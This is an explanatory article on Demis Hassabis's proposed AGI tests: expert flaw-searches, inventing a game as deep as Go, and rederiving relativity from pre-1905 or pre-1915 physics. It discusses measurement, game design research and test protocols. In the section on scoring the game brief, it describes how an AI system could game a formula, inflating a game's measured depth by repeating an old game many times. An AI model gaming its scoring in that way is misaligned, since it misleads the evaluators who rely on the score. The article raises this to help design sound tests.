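# Demis Hassabis's proposed tests for AGI: inventing Go and rederiving relativity

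## What Hassabis means by AGI, and the search for flaws by expert teams

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system whose abilities are as broad as a person's. Researchers disagree about how to recognise such a system. They commonly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an answer key, but Demis Hassabis does not think a high score on one is enough to show that a system is AGI. He would test whether a system could invent a game as deep as the board game Go, and whether a system that knew only the physics of about 1900 could arrive at relativity as Einstein did. He would also give the system to a few hundred leading experts for a month or two to see whether any of them found an obvious flaw.

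Hassabis was a chess prodigy, video game developer and neuroscientist before he co-founded the AI company DeepMind (McDowell, 2026). He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. He stepped down as chief executive in August 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). He is now chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

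### The brain as the standard

Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities that humans have, and he says he has used that definition for the 20 to 30 years he has worked on the problem. "And I mean all," he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, according to heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*. In a February 2026 talk at the Indian Institute of Science (IISc), transcribed in IISc's *Fireside Chat*, he explained that he uses this standard because the human brain is the only known proof that general intelligence is possible. Anyone testing for generality therefore has only one example to compare against. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, from July 2025, he also argues that the brain is roughly a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can in principle carry out any computation. He sees modern civilisation, which people built with their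 brains, as a sign of how general the brain is.

This argument supports a weaker conclusion than the one Hassabis draws from it. An existence proof shows that the brain's abilities, taken together, are enough for general intelligence, but not that each of them is necessary. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, acknowledges that some aspects of human cognition are probably irrelevant to artificial systems. So a system could lack one human ability and still be general in most senses that matter. But nobody yet knows which abilities are dispensable, and a standard that demands all of them at least prevents developers from leaving out the inconvenient ones.

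The standard also demands far more than economic usefulness. A system could take over a lot of paid office work without ever proposing a hypothesis of its own, and by Hassabis's definition it would not be AGI, however much revenue it produced. Heise online also reports his complaint that AGI should not be a marketing term, which a definition based on revenue would come close to making it.

Hassabis objects to benchmark scores because current systems perform inconsistently. At IISc he pointed out that they can win gold medals on International Mathematical Olympiad questions but still fail at relatively simple maths problems "if you pose them in a certain way". He calls this mix of great strength on some tasks and surprising weakness on others that look easier "jagged intelligence". He made the same point in a conversation with the mathematician Hannah Fry, calling the inconsistency one of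 the key things to fix before AGI, according to an unofficial transcript on the site Versolexis. A person who can solve an Olympiad problem can almost certainly do school algebra, so an examiner can set a few hard questions and infer the rest. That inference fails with a jagged system, so a high score is evidence of little beyond its ability on the tasks in the benchmark.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025) measured this pattern. It used an established psychological theory to divide human cognition into ten domains and adapted human tests for AI models, with a well-educated adult as the standard. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. They did well where knowledge was enough but had critical deficits elsewhere, especially in storing long-term memories. Both models are now old, so these scores don't describe current models.

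### Dates and forecasts

Hassabis has described his tests in several interviews, and the details vary. The question "could a system invent Go?" dates from his interview with Kantrowitz (2025), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, in the newsletter Big Technology on 23 January 2025. He said there that his benchmark for AGI had always included the ability to invent scientific hypotheses as well as prove existing ones, and he gave relativity as an example alongside Go. In July, speaking to Fridman, he added the search for flaws by expert teams and gave the relativity test a knowledge cutoff of 1900, meaning that the system's training data would include nothing written after that date. The version with a 1901 cutoff and special relativity as the target dates from around September 2025, when he spoke at the All-In Summit; The Singju Post, which carries a transcript, dates that interview to 13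 September. By his IISc talk on 17 February 2026, the cutoff had moved to 1911 and the target to general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915 (the transcript mistakenly has "1950"). The institute's own transcript shows that he gave the 1911 version there, though some coverage from that month points to the India AI Impact Summit.

Hassabis's forecasts have also changed. In January 2025 he thought AGI was three to five years away, and in July he gave it a 50% chance by 2030. *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), from the Chinese news site The Paper (澎湃新闻), lists his forecasts for 2026. In April he saw a very good chance within five years, and in June, at Stanford, he said three to five years, give or take one. In August, when he left the chief executive's job, he said only that AGI was "close at hand", according to ANI's *Alphabet AI Shakeup* (2026). A Wall Street Journal profile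 in October gave a figure of two to three years and quoted him as saying "I'm updating nearer and nearer", as Kanchwala reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

On the calendar he has moved less than this suggests. Three to five years from January 2025 is early 2028 to early 2030. Two to three years from October 2026 is late 2028 to late 2029, which sits inside the older window. Hassabis had let the date drift later in the first half of 2026 and has now pulled it back. (Heise online even has five to ten years, from his conversation with Kantrowitz.)

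His list of what AI systems lack has changed more. In January 2025 he named reasoning, hierarchical planning and long-term memory. At IISc a year later he named creativity, continual learning and long-term planning, but not reasoning. Both times he complained that the systems are inconsistent and do not invent. The Go and relativity tests look for invention, while the search by expert teams looks for inconsistency.

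### A battery of tasks, then the experts

When Fridman asked how anyone would know that AGI had arrived, Hassabis proposed two steps. Testers would first run a "brute force" battery of tens of thousands of cognitive tasks that humans can do. Then a few hundred leading specialists, "the Terence Taos of each subject area" (Tao is a mathematician), would have "a month or two" to look for "an obvious flaw". If they found none, Hassabis said, "you can be pretty confident we have a fully general system".

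Hassabis did not say who would pick the experts, what access they would have, or how anyone would settle disputes about what counts as a flaw.

The battery is still a benchmark, though a very large one. Its writers fix the questions in advance, so it covers only the weaknesses they thought of, and a developer can train towards it, deliberately or not. An expert can choose each question based on the last answer. If a system gets a problem right, the expert can reword it, change an assumption, or ask for an easier version. A fixed list will mostly miss the jaggedness Hassabis describes, in which a system fails a simple problem when someone poses it in a certain way, but a persistent expert will find it quickly.

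An expert can also mark an answer without an answer key. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, a study led from Yale University, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) investigated why leading models scored so poorly on physics benchmarks when working physicists found them strong. For four of the six benchmarks they studied, they collected all 250 questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had failed at every attempt, and gave each to a physicist who knew the subfield. The physicists attributed 143 of the failures to flaws in the benchmark itself, such as a wrong reference answer, an ambiguous question or a missing assumption. In another 95 cases, the automatic grader had rejected a correct answer. In the remaining 12, the model had made an error.

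One grading fault occurred on a problem about the tension in a rope around three balls, each of weight *P*. The model answered *P*/(3√6), and the grader gave it zero, although the answer key had the same quantity written as √6*P*/18.

On the other two benchmarks, the team reviewed every question it had the expertise for, whether or not the model had failed, and found seven more model errors, bringing the total to 19 of the 308 faults overall. After the physicists repaired or removed the bad questions, GPT-5.6-Sol's average rose from 32.3% to 87.5% on CritPt, a set of research-level problems, and from 47.3% to 78.7% on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam. The before and after scores cover different sets of questions, so the exact size of the increases means little. But discarding hard questions does not explain the CritPt result, because the model already scored 82.6% on the 56 problems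 under review when the team replaced only the grading and reference answers with its own and left the wording unchanged.

However, on the four benchmarks that supplied the 250 cases, the physicists looked only at failures, so they would have missed any wrong answer that a grader had passed. The figure of 12 in 250 therefore measures how often a recorded failure was real, but not how often a recorded success was.

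Hassabis can take this as support, since experts were needed to tell whether the model or the test was wrong. It is also a warning for whoever runs the expert search, because a reported flaw can be wrong. A second expert would need to check each one before it counted, and finding those experts can be difficult. Ansari and colleagues could review only 56 of CritPt's 70 problems because they had too few experts in the right subfields, even though CritPt covers only physics and its text questions have definite answers.

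Experts might be useful for testing a system on open questions. Ansari and colleagues also set GPT-based agents to work on several unsolved problems in theoretical physics, using methods that had succeeded on open problems in mathematics, but the agents did not fully solve any. John Sous, one of the Yale team, told The News International (*Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?*, 2026) that AI will do extremely well on any well-defined problem, however hard. He called building a model of something confusing a "very artistic" process and said it is "not clear yet" whether AI can run research from end to end. That kind of work has no answer key, but an expert with a month available could at least try the system on it.

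### What "no flaw found" would prove

Suppose a system fails on some fraction *p* of a large pool of tasks, and testers draw *n* tasks from the pool independently and at random. The chance that it passes all of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To get an upper limit on *p* with 95% confidence, set that chance equal to 0.05 and solve:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n*.

For 300 tasks without a failure, the limit is just under 1%. At a 1% failure rate, someone who gave the system a hundred tasks a day would see about one failure a day. For 30,000 tasks without a failure, about the scale of Hassabis's battery, the limit is 0.01%.

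Experts, however, choose questions where they suspect weakness instead of sampling at random. A clean result is therefore stronger evidence against the flaws they looked for, but it is not an estimate of how often the system fails in ordinary use. Their questions are also not independent. Three hundred questions that are variations on ten ideas may provide little more evidence than ten independent questions, and for *n* = 10 the same formula gives a limit of 26%.

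Treating the experts as the sample is more informative. Suppose there is a flaw that each of 300 experts has a 1% chance of finding during the month. The chance that all of them miss it is 0.99³⁰⁰, about 5%, so they would probably find even a well-hidden flaw. But this assumes that every expert is in a position to find it. If only three of them work in the specialty where the flaw lies, and each has a 30% chance of finding it, all three will miss it about a third of the time, so the panel's makeup matters more than its size. A panel of leading experts from each academic subject would also have nobody responsible for abilities that fall outside every subject, such as remembering what a colleague asked for last week.

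### Whose errors count as flaws

Fridman objected that experts might take the system's astonishing abilities for granted within weeks and then focus on the one thing it does badly. He added that humans have plenty of limits too, giving his own halting speech as an example. Hassabis largely agreed, and said that in addition to the blanket testing he would look for "lighthouse moments" like Move 37, the unexpected move that DeepMind's program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Such moments could impress people, but experts would still have no way to decide from them which errors to forgive.

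A sensible rule would be to count a failure only where competent humans reliably succeed under the same conditions, and Hassabis's battery of tasks "that humans can do" is in that spirit. But "humans" could mean the best experts in each field or ordinary adults. If each expert marks the system against the best work in their own field, it has to match all of the best people at once, and no single person has both Terence Tao's mathematical ability and a leading historian's command of the archives. Comparing the system with an ordinary adult would leave little need for experts of Tao's calibre. Hassabis's definition, which stresses *all* human capabilities, seems to point to the harsher standard.

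A model can also answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next, so the organisers would have to decide beforehand in how many fresh attempts a reported error must recur to count as a flaw. On the repaired questions from Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6-Sol was right in 78.7% of attempts, but it got 91.4% of the questions right at least once in four tries. On at least a sixth of the questions, then, it was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Some errors do recur consistently. One problem asked for the sum of three numbers, which the model correctly worked out as 48, 16 and 128, but in all four attempts it added their reciprocals instead.

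The experts may be mistaken about what counts as a flaw. Fridman remarked that when AI-generated code looks wrong to him, he has to ask whether the error is his own, and Hassabis expected programmers to check such code with the help of other AI tools. When Fridman wondered earlier whether even experts might miss a breakthrough, Hassabis replied that he might not find Magnus Carlsen's best chess move, but Carlsen could explain it to him afterwards. Hassabis regards explaining things simply as part of intelligence. The system could therefore defend its answers to the panel. This works well where there is an independent check, such as a proof or the result of a game, and less well where the panel has only a persuasive explanation. The developer should not make the final decision, because its announcement depends on the outcome. Burnell and colleagues want an independent third party to audit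 both the tasks and the results of AGI evaluations, and disputed flaws could go to the same auditor.

Companies often update their systems, which complicates a search lasting a month or two. If the developer patches each flaw as it is reported, the experts will not have tested the final version for the full period, and a patch may fix the reported example without fixing the underlying weakness. Freezing the system would prevent such patches, but it would also disable continual learning, one of the abilities being tested. Hassabis lists continual learning among the abilities that current systems lack, and he told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, that the problem "has not been cracked yet". A system with this ability would learn from the experts as they questioned it. It might be better to bar the developer from changing the system, let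 it learn whatever it can, and bring in a second panel at the end with questions it has not seen.

### Google DeepMind's own framework

Burnell and colleagues, including DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, start from the same idea of AGI as Hassabis, a system with the cognitive capabilities of humans, but propose a test much more like an exam. They divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and steering one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine these. They want each faculty tested with varied tasks that developers have never seen, some easy for people and some at the limit of human ability.

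They also specify the human comparison group, which Hassabis does not. A representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would do the same tasks as the system, under the same conditions and with the same tools. The resulting profile shows what share of the sample the system beats on each faculty. A system below the median on even one faculty has a significant weakness. This lets testers measure jaggedness even when a system's average is strong. They favour testing the whole system, with its built-in tools, over testing the bare model.

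Most of this does not exist yet. In March 2026 Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They write that even a system in the 99th percentile on all ten faculties would need "further scrutiny" before anyone drew conclusions, because no practical sample captures the full range of what humans can do. The expert search could provide some of that scrutiny, since Hassabis's panel would consist almost entirely of people at the level of Terence Tao, whom a representative sample of a few thousand adults would probably not include.

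Burnell and colleagues disagree with Hassabis about how to test creativity. He wants to see an AI invent something, while they propose measuring the processes behind creativity, such as the ability to produce many distinct ideas. They leave creativity itself off their list of faculties because they consider the quality of a truly new thing subjective and hard to score.

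## Could an AI system invent a game as deep as Go?

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 intersections of a 19 × 19 grid. A player captures a stone or connected group by filling the last empty point next to it. Neither player may immediately restore the previous position. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. These are nearly all the rules, yet people have studied how to play well for more than two thousand years.

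Go was hard for computers because it has a far larger search space than chess and nobody knew an easy way to evaluate a position, as Allen notes in *Demis Hassabis* (2017). DeepMind trained AlphaGo on human games, so that one neural network could suggest plausible moves and another could estimate who was winning. DeepMind combined these networks with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations and spends more time on the promising ones. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one. Move 37 of the second game was so surprising that the commentators took it for a mistake, according to *Creativity and AI at the RA* (Chadwick, 2018), an account of a lecture by Hassabis. DeepMind said AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing it at about one in 10,000.

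Hassabis said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in July 2025 that a model captures what people already know, and that a search on top of it can reach something new, provided it has an objective to guide it. AlphaGo had a very clear objective because the rules of Go define a win, and it didn't have to judge whether Go was worth playing.

### Three kinds of creativity

Hassabis had been asking whether a machine could invent Go since at least 2022, before he presented the question to Kantrowitz as part of a benchmark for AGI. He raised it in his first interview with Fridman, which Huberman Lab's *Demis Hassabis* (2022) dates to 1 July 2022. He defined creativity there as producing something original that is useful for a purpose, and divided it into three levels. The lowest is interpolation, a kind of averaging in which a system sees millions of pictures of cats and produces an average-looking cat.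 The second is extrapolation, his word for what AlphaGo did when it played millions of games against itself and found strategies that no human had thought of. The highest is invention, which would mean coming up with a game like chess or Go. He thought AI could already do the first two.

Hassabis may have distinguished the three levels earlier. He lectured on creativity and AI at the Royal Academy of Arts in 2018. Chadwick's account of that lecture covers move 37 and an earlier program that taught itself Atari games, but not the three levels.

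David Silver, who led the AlphaGo research, rates this kind of play more highly than Hassabis does. MIT Technology Review's *How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own* (2019) quotes him as saying that AlphaZero, a successor that learned without studying human games, shows "the essence of creativity". He and Hassabis agree about what the programs did but disagree about whether it matters that someone else chose the problem.

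The second and third levels are also less distinct than they seem. If someone wrote a formal language in which every board game is a short program, a system could search through games much as AlphaGo searched through moves. Inventing a game would then be extrapolation in a larger space. The third level would be left with creating the language, or deciding which games in it are good.

### Turning the brief into measurements

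In the same 2022 interview, Hassabis said he would ask a human designer for a game that takes "only five minutes to learn" but "many lifetimes to master", that is "aesthetically beautiful", and that people can finish in three or four hours. By July 2025 he had shortened this to a game as deep, beautiful and elegant as Go.

Two of these requirements are easy to measure. Testers can time how long newcomers need before they can play a legal game without correction. They can also record how long games last. At a minute a move, a 240-move game takes four hours.

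Hassabis often mentions that Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, but a game can have that many positions without being deep. If Go had no captures and the player who placed the last stone won, it would have roughly 10¹⁷¹ positions, more than the real game. But the board has 361 points, an odd number, so the first player would always win and there would be no skill to learn.

Depth is better understood as a ladder of skill levels. The Elo system, which many chess and Go organisations use to rate players, predicts the stronger player's expected score *E* from the rating gap *d*:

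*E* = 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

One level is the rating gap at which the stronger player wins 75% of games. In the Elo formula, an expected score of *E* = 0.75 gives a gap of *d* = 400 × log₁₀ 3, or about 191 points. If the best player in the world is 4,000 points above a beginner, the game has about 21 levels. A game with a range of 2,500 points has about 13. In noughts and crosses, a child can reach the top level in an afternoon, and every game between good players is a draw.

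The stronger player's odds of winning triple with each level, so over 21 levels they reach about ten billion to one. Testers can't measure odds that long by matching the best player against a beginner, so they have to find players in between and add up the gaps in skill.

A new game has no players to rate, so testers would program the rules, let an agent learn by playing against itself, and save a copy of it at regular intervals. They would then rate the copies in a tournament and count the 191-point steps from the weakest to the strongest. Fridman suggested a similar test to Hassabis in 2022, which was to watch an AI system learn the game from scratch and treat a long journey to mastery as a promising sign.

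The count should start at the level of a human novice, because an untrained agent moves at random and plays worse than a beginner. If the agent stops improving, it may have nothing left to learn about the game or it may be stuck, and only different agents with more computing time can show which. Elo also assumes that strength is a single quantity, so it misleads when A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A.

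Even a correct count of skill levels would measure the game's depth only for machines. A game based on breaking codes might have many skill levels for computers while every human stayed at the lowest. Testers would therefore also need people to play for weeks or months, to see whether they kept improving and could explain what they had learned.

Self-play might measure some of the things that players find beautiful in a game, but not beauty itself. Hassabis thinks chess is compelling partly because the bishop and the knight move so differently yet are worth about the same, so exchanging one for the other changes the character of the game without deciding it. Self-play can estimate the value of each piece, but it cannot show whether anyone will care about the difference between them or still want to play in twenty years.

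### Games that machines have already made

The best-known machine-made board game is older than AlphaGo. It came from Ludi, a program that Cameron Browne, a researcher in Australia, built in the 2000s and described in his book *Evolutionary Game Design* (2011). Browne supplied a language for writing rules, 79 existing games and 57 measures of quality, such as balance, length and drama (whether a player who is losing can recover). He had learned which measures matched human taste by asking people to rank the existing games. Ludi combined and mutated the games' rules to produce 1,389 new games, then scored them by playing against itself. Only 19 of the new games were viable, and people then tried those.

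One of them, Yavalath, went on sale in 2009. Players take turns placing a piece on a board of hexagons. A player who makes four in a row wins, but one who makes only three in a row loses. Together, these ordinary-sounding rules let a player threaten to make four in a row at a point where the opponent can block only by completing a losing three.

This is some evidence against a limitation that Hassabis described on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He said that traditional evolutionary methods failed to evolve new properties and always produced a subset of what people had put in. That is true of Yavalath's rules but not of its tactics. Still, a good tactic is not enough to make a game nearly as deep as Go, and Yavalath has a much smaller following.

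*Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), by Tomašev, Paquet, Hassabis and the former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik, tested nine altered versions of chess. One abolished castling, another let players capture their own pieces, and another let pawns advance two squares on any move instead of only their first. AlphaZero learned each version from scratch and supplied expert play that human players would have taken years to develop. The team compared how often games were drawn, how varied the openings were and how much the pieces were worth, and Kramnik judged whether the play was interesting. The study shows that self-play can help people evaluate a new game quickly, but people chose all the rules. In 2022 Hassabis imagined a tool that would go further by playing a designer's game tens of millions of times overnight and adjusting the rules itself.

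GAVEL (2024), by Todd, Padula and colleagues, also evolved game rules, but used a language model to change them. It uses Ludii, a system that describes over a thousand board games in terms of ludemes, or units of play. The researchers trained the model to fill in missing parts of Ludii game descriptions. GAVEL repeatedly removes part of a game, has the model write a replacement, and tests the result by automated play. It keeps the best game of each of many kinds, so that one successful design doesn't take over. People supplied the language, the library of games and the scoring, which covers balance, how often games end decisively, and whether players have real choices.

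GAVEL also scores strategic depth, but only by how often an agent that searches ahead beats one that moves at random. This tests for little more than the first step on the ladder described above, so even a simple game like noughts and crosses would score quite well.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly improved the tools. *Boardwalk* (Becker, de Oliveira and colleagues, 2025) and *Usando LLMs para Programar Jogos de Tabuleiro e Variações* (2025) have language models write the code for board games, and the second also covers variations on known games. *Grammar and Gameplay-aligned RL for Game Description Generation with LLMs* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to make a model's game descriptions valid and playable as intended. *Ludax* (2025) runs board games on graphics chips. This could be important because measuring a game's full ladder means training an agent on it, which is practical for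 thousands of candidates only if play is very fast. *Scalable Board Expansion within a General Game System* (2026) still describes language-model game generation as mutating and recombining existing rules.

None of these projects was designed to pass Hassabis's test, and none produced a game with a measured depth close to Go's. They also provide little evidence about what the strongest current models can do. On the podcast in July 2025, Hassabis said that the systems of the time wouldn't know what to do with a prompt as vague as "invent a game as good as Go". Today's coding agents could at least make a serious attempt by writing rules, programming them, training players and revising whatever turned out to be shallow. It is an open question how good the resulting games would be, but running the experiment would be fairly cheap.

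### If the brief becomes a score

Hassabis said in the same conversation that systems are very good at improving something once people have narrowed it down to a specific goal. This is a problem for his own test, because if testers write the brief as a formula, a system can pass by searching for rules that maximise it, and the testers will have done much of the creative work by writing the formula.

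An AI system could also game a formula. Suppose the score counts skill levels, and the system proposes a new game that consists of playing an old one 101 times, with the match going to whoever wins more games. A player who wins 55% of single games will win about 84% of matches. Between closely matched players, the rating gaps grow roughly eightfold, which adds skill levels although there is nothing new to learn. Hassabis's limit of three or four hours would rule this out, so it does more than make the game convenient. But a strong search would find other tricks that nobody had thought to rule out.

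Success through search can still have value. AlphaGo had a precise objective, and professionals still learned something from move 37. If a system used search to produce a game that people studied for generations, it would be odd to say the system hadn't invented it. But we would learn less about the system, because a simple search with an excellent formula might have produced the same game.

A sensible test would give the system only the vague brief and keep the testers' measurements secret. The system would then have to decide what depth and elegance mean, build its own ways to measure them, and notice when a dull game scored well. Hassabis says current systems lack this ability to turn a vague request into a tractable problem.

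A jury would have to judge the game's beauty. According to the Royal Television Society's *Will smart machines out-create us?*, Hassabis said in 2015 that humans have "aesthetic judgement" and that machines were a long way from true creativity. The jury could start with a blind trial. Experienced players would spend several months with a mixture of unfamiliar games, without knowing which were designed by humans and which by the system. The organisers would record which games the players kept playing once they were free to stop, and whether they were still finding new ideas at the end. This would identify the shallow games, but it couldn't show that a game will hold players' interest for lifetimes.

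Requiring an AI system to invent Go also demands more than any known individual has done, which is hard to reconcile with a definition of AGI based on what a human brain can do. Go's rules and board developed over centuries, and Hassabis says that humanity balanced the pieces in chess over hundreds of years. As far as anyone knows, no one person invented either game in its present form. Hex is a fairer comparison. The Danish polymath Piet Hein invented it in 1942, and the mathematician John Nash reinvented it a few years later. Each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board of hexagons, and the game is deep despite having almost no rules. A system that could invent a game comparable to Hex would match the best individual designers.

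### Invention or variation

A language model's training data probably includes the rules of thousands of games and decades of discussion about them. Because the test requires a new game, the model can't just reproduce one from that data, but it can change a known game slightly and present the result as new.

Comparing the rules would catch obvious copies of existing games, and researchers have published ways to measure the distance between board games. But similar rules can produce very different games. Removing captures from Go is a small edit that destroys the game. Yavalath adds just one condition to other games about making lines, and it changes how people have to think. Go also consists of simple parts, so a test of invention can't require unfamiliar ones.

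A better test would measure whether existing skill carries over. Testers could recruit people, or train agents, that play the most similar known games well, then compare how quickly these experts and equally capable newcomers learn the new game. If the experts rank near the top from the start, the system has produced a variation. If they soon lose their advantage and everyone has to work out new principles, the game deserves to be called an invention, even if every rule in it has appeared before.

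## What the relativity test asks a system to discover

The training data cutoff in the relativity test determines what the system has to discover. With Hassabis's 1901 cutoff, it has to discover special relativity, Einstein's 1905 theory of space and time for observers moving at constant velocity. With his 1911 cutoff, special relativity is already in the training data, and the system has to discover general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity.

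### Special relativity from the physics of 1901

By 1901 most of the ingredients were in print. Maxwell's equations, from the 1860s, described light as an electromagnetic wave with a fixed speed *c*, about 300,000 kilometres a second. Physicists assumed that this was its speed through the ether, a medium they thought filled all space. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect Earth's motion through the ether by comparing light travelling in two perpendicular directions, and found no significant difference. Hendrik Lorentz and others then worked out most of the Lorentz transformations, which convert one observer's measurements of position and time into those of another observer moving at speed *v*. In its final form, the equation for time is:

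*t*′ = (*t* − *vx*/*c*²) / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²)

In *LLMs can't jump*, the Google DeepMind researcher Tom Zahavy (2026) writes that the mathematician Henri Poincaré regarded *t*′ as "fictitious time". Einstein took it to be simply time. He based his theory on two postulates: the laws of physics are the same for all observers moving at constant velocity, and they all measure the same speed of light in a vacuum.

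A light clock shows what follows from these postulates. It has two mirrors, one a distance *L* above the other, with a pulse of light bouncing between them. For someone travelling with the clock, a round trip takes *T*₀ = 2*L*/*c*. Someone who sees the clock move sideways at speed *v* measures a different time, *T*. The clock moves a distance *vT* during the round trip, so the light follows two diagonals, each √(*L*² + (*vT*/2)²) long. It still travels at *c*, so:

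*cT* = 2√(*L*² + (*vT*/2)²)

Squaring both sides and solving for *T* gives:

*T* = *T*₀ / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²)

At 60% of the speed of light, the square root is 0.8, so *T* is 1.25 times *T*₀. The moving clock takes 1.25 seconds to tick off one second.

Michelson and Morley had already used this algebra, with the same diagonal path, to calculate how long light should take to travel at right angles to Earth's motion. But in their theory, people travelling with the clock would also measure the longer time, and could tell from it that they were moving through the ether. Einstein's first postulate rules this out. Everything the travellers carry, including their heartbeats, must slow by the same factor, so they notice no change. They can also say that they are at rest and that the other observer's clock is slow.

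Both observers can be right only if they disagree about which events happen at the same time. Suppose one observer records two events as simultaneous and one light-second apart (the distance light covers in a second). For an observer moving along the line between them at 60% of the speed of light, the equation for *t*′ gives a gap of 0.75 seconds between the events. A system with a 1901 cutoff would have most of the equations but would still have to give up the idea of a single time shared by everyone.

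### General relativity from the physics of 1911

In 1907 Einstein added the equivalence principle, which holds that within a small region nobody can tell gravity from acceleration. If a rocket accelerates a closed box through empty space, objects dropped inside it fall to the floor just as they do on Earth. A ray of light crossing the box would also seem to curve downwards, so gravity should bend light too. In a paper he finished in June 1911, Einstein calculated that the Sun would deflect a ray grazing its edge by 0.83 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Zahavy dates the prediction to 1912, but the training data would include the 1911 paper if the cutoff were the end of that year. A cutoff at the start of 1911 would exclude it.

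Curved spacetime was still missing, as were the field equations, which specify how matter and energy curve it. They doubled the predicted deflection:

1911: deflection = 2*GM*/(*c*²*R*)

1915: deflection = 4*GM*/(*c*²*R*)

Here *G* is the gravitational constant, and *M* and *R* are the Sun's mass and radius. The 1911 formula includes only gravity's effect on time, and the curvature of space causes the other half of the deflection. The corrected figure was 1.7 arcseconds.

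General relativity also explained Mercury's orbit, an ellipse that slowly rotates. The pull of the other planets accounts for all but 43 arcseconds of this rotation per century. The new theory gives an extra rotation of 6*πGM*/(*c*²*a*(1 − *e*²)) per orbit, where *a* is half the length of the ellipse and *e* measures how elongated it is. This comes to about 0.10 arcseconds per orbit, or 43 over the 415 orbits in a century, with no constant to adjust.

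The light-bending figure is more useful to a grader than the Mercury one. Astronomers had known about Mercury's 43 arcseconds since the 19th century, so a system could work backwards from that number. Paul Gerber, a German teacher, published a formula in 1898 that gave the right answer, but his derivation was unsound. Nobody had predicted 1.7 arcseconds for light bending by 1911, so obtaining both numbers from the same equations would be much harder to fake.

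The language of the training data matters too. Michelson and Morley published in English, and Lorentz sometimes did, so an English corpus might be enough for the 1901 test. But Einstein published his papers of 1905, 1907 and 1911 in German. A system trained only on English text up to 1911 would lack most of his work and would probably have to rediscover the equivalence principle as well.

### A formal protocol

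Hassabis has only sketched the test. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld, 2025) gives a detailed protocol. A committee of scientists, historians of science and AI researchers would review the developer's training procedure before announcing which breakthrough the system had to reproduce. The committee would assemble all the data available before the breakthrough, and none from later, for the developer to train the system on. It would then pose questions that scientists of the period were trying to answer, without giving hints or suggesting that an answer existed.

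When the system asked for an experiment, a separate team would supply any result that scientists of the time could have obtained. If the experiment needed apparatus those scientists lacked, the system would first have to invent it. The team could refuse experiments that cost far more than the original discovery did. The system would pass if it produced ideas "formally equivalent" to the historical ones, or a theory that included them. In May 2026 the three published a shorter version with the computer scientists David Harel and Peter Stone, in which they warn against highlighting facts known to be crucial only in hindsight.

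Yet both versions suggest asking the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. Time dilation is a result of special relativity, so asking about it reveals part of the answer. A fairer question would be why every attempt to detect Earth's motion through the ether had failed.

Experiments could also leak the answer. A system with the 1911 data could ask for photographs of stars near the Sun during an eclipse, to check the predicted deflection of 0.83 arcseconds. Astronomers of the time could have taken them, so under the protocol the team might have to reveal that the true figure is about twice as large. The team could refuse on the grounds that Einstein developed general relativity without this measurement, which he didn't have until 1919.

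Formal equivalence is also a weak criterion for special relativity. By 1904 Lorentz had an ether theory that made nearly all of Einstein's predictions. A system that completed Lorentz's equations and kept the ether might pass without changing its account of time. Graders would have to check how simultaneity is defined in its theory and whether the ether still has any role in it.

Benrimoh and colleagues originally proposed this as a test of superintelligence, meaning intelligence far beyond that of humans. They argue that a system that passes has at least matched the greatest human insights and may be able to surpass them, but a system that fails could still become superintelligent. Hassabis uses much the same experiment to test for AGI, and he counts failure against a system because AGI must be capable of scientific invention. Both could be right about what a pass would mean, but a pass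 in physics would not show that a system had all the other human abilities in Hassabis's definition.

### Zahavy's argument about abduction

Zahavy doubts that current language models could invent general relativity. His argument uses the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's three kinds of inference. Deduction applies a rule to a case to get a result. Induction generalises from many cases to a rule. Abduction starts from a surprising result and proposes a new hypothesis that would explain it. Zahavy thinks language models have mastered induction and are rapidly mastering deduction, but lack the kind of abduction that Einstein used.

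He argues that induction was insufficient because there was almost nothing to generalise from. Newton's theory fitted nearly every observation. Experiments had shown, to about one part in a billion, that an object's resistance to acceleration matches the pull of gravity on it. Mercury's orbit was the only known anomaly, and astronomers had attributed it to an undiscovered planet called Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had little error to reduce, and might have added Vulcan rather than revise its theory of space and time.

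Models can also miss the underlying law when data are plentiful. 张 (2026) reports in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* that the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues gave an AI model many simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws. The model produced a different wrong law of gravity for each system instead of one law for all of them.

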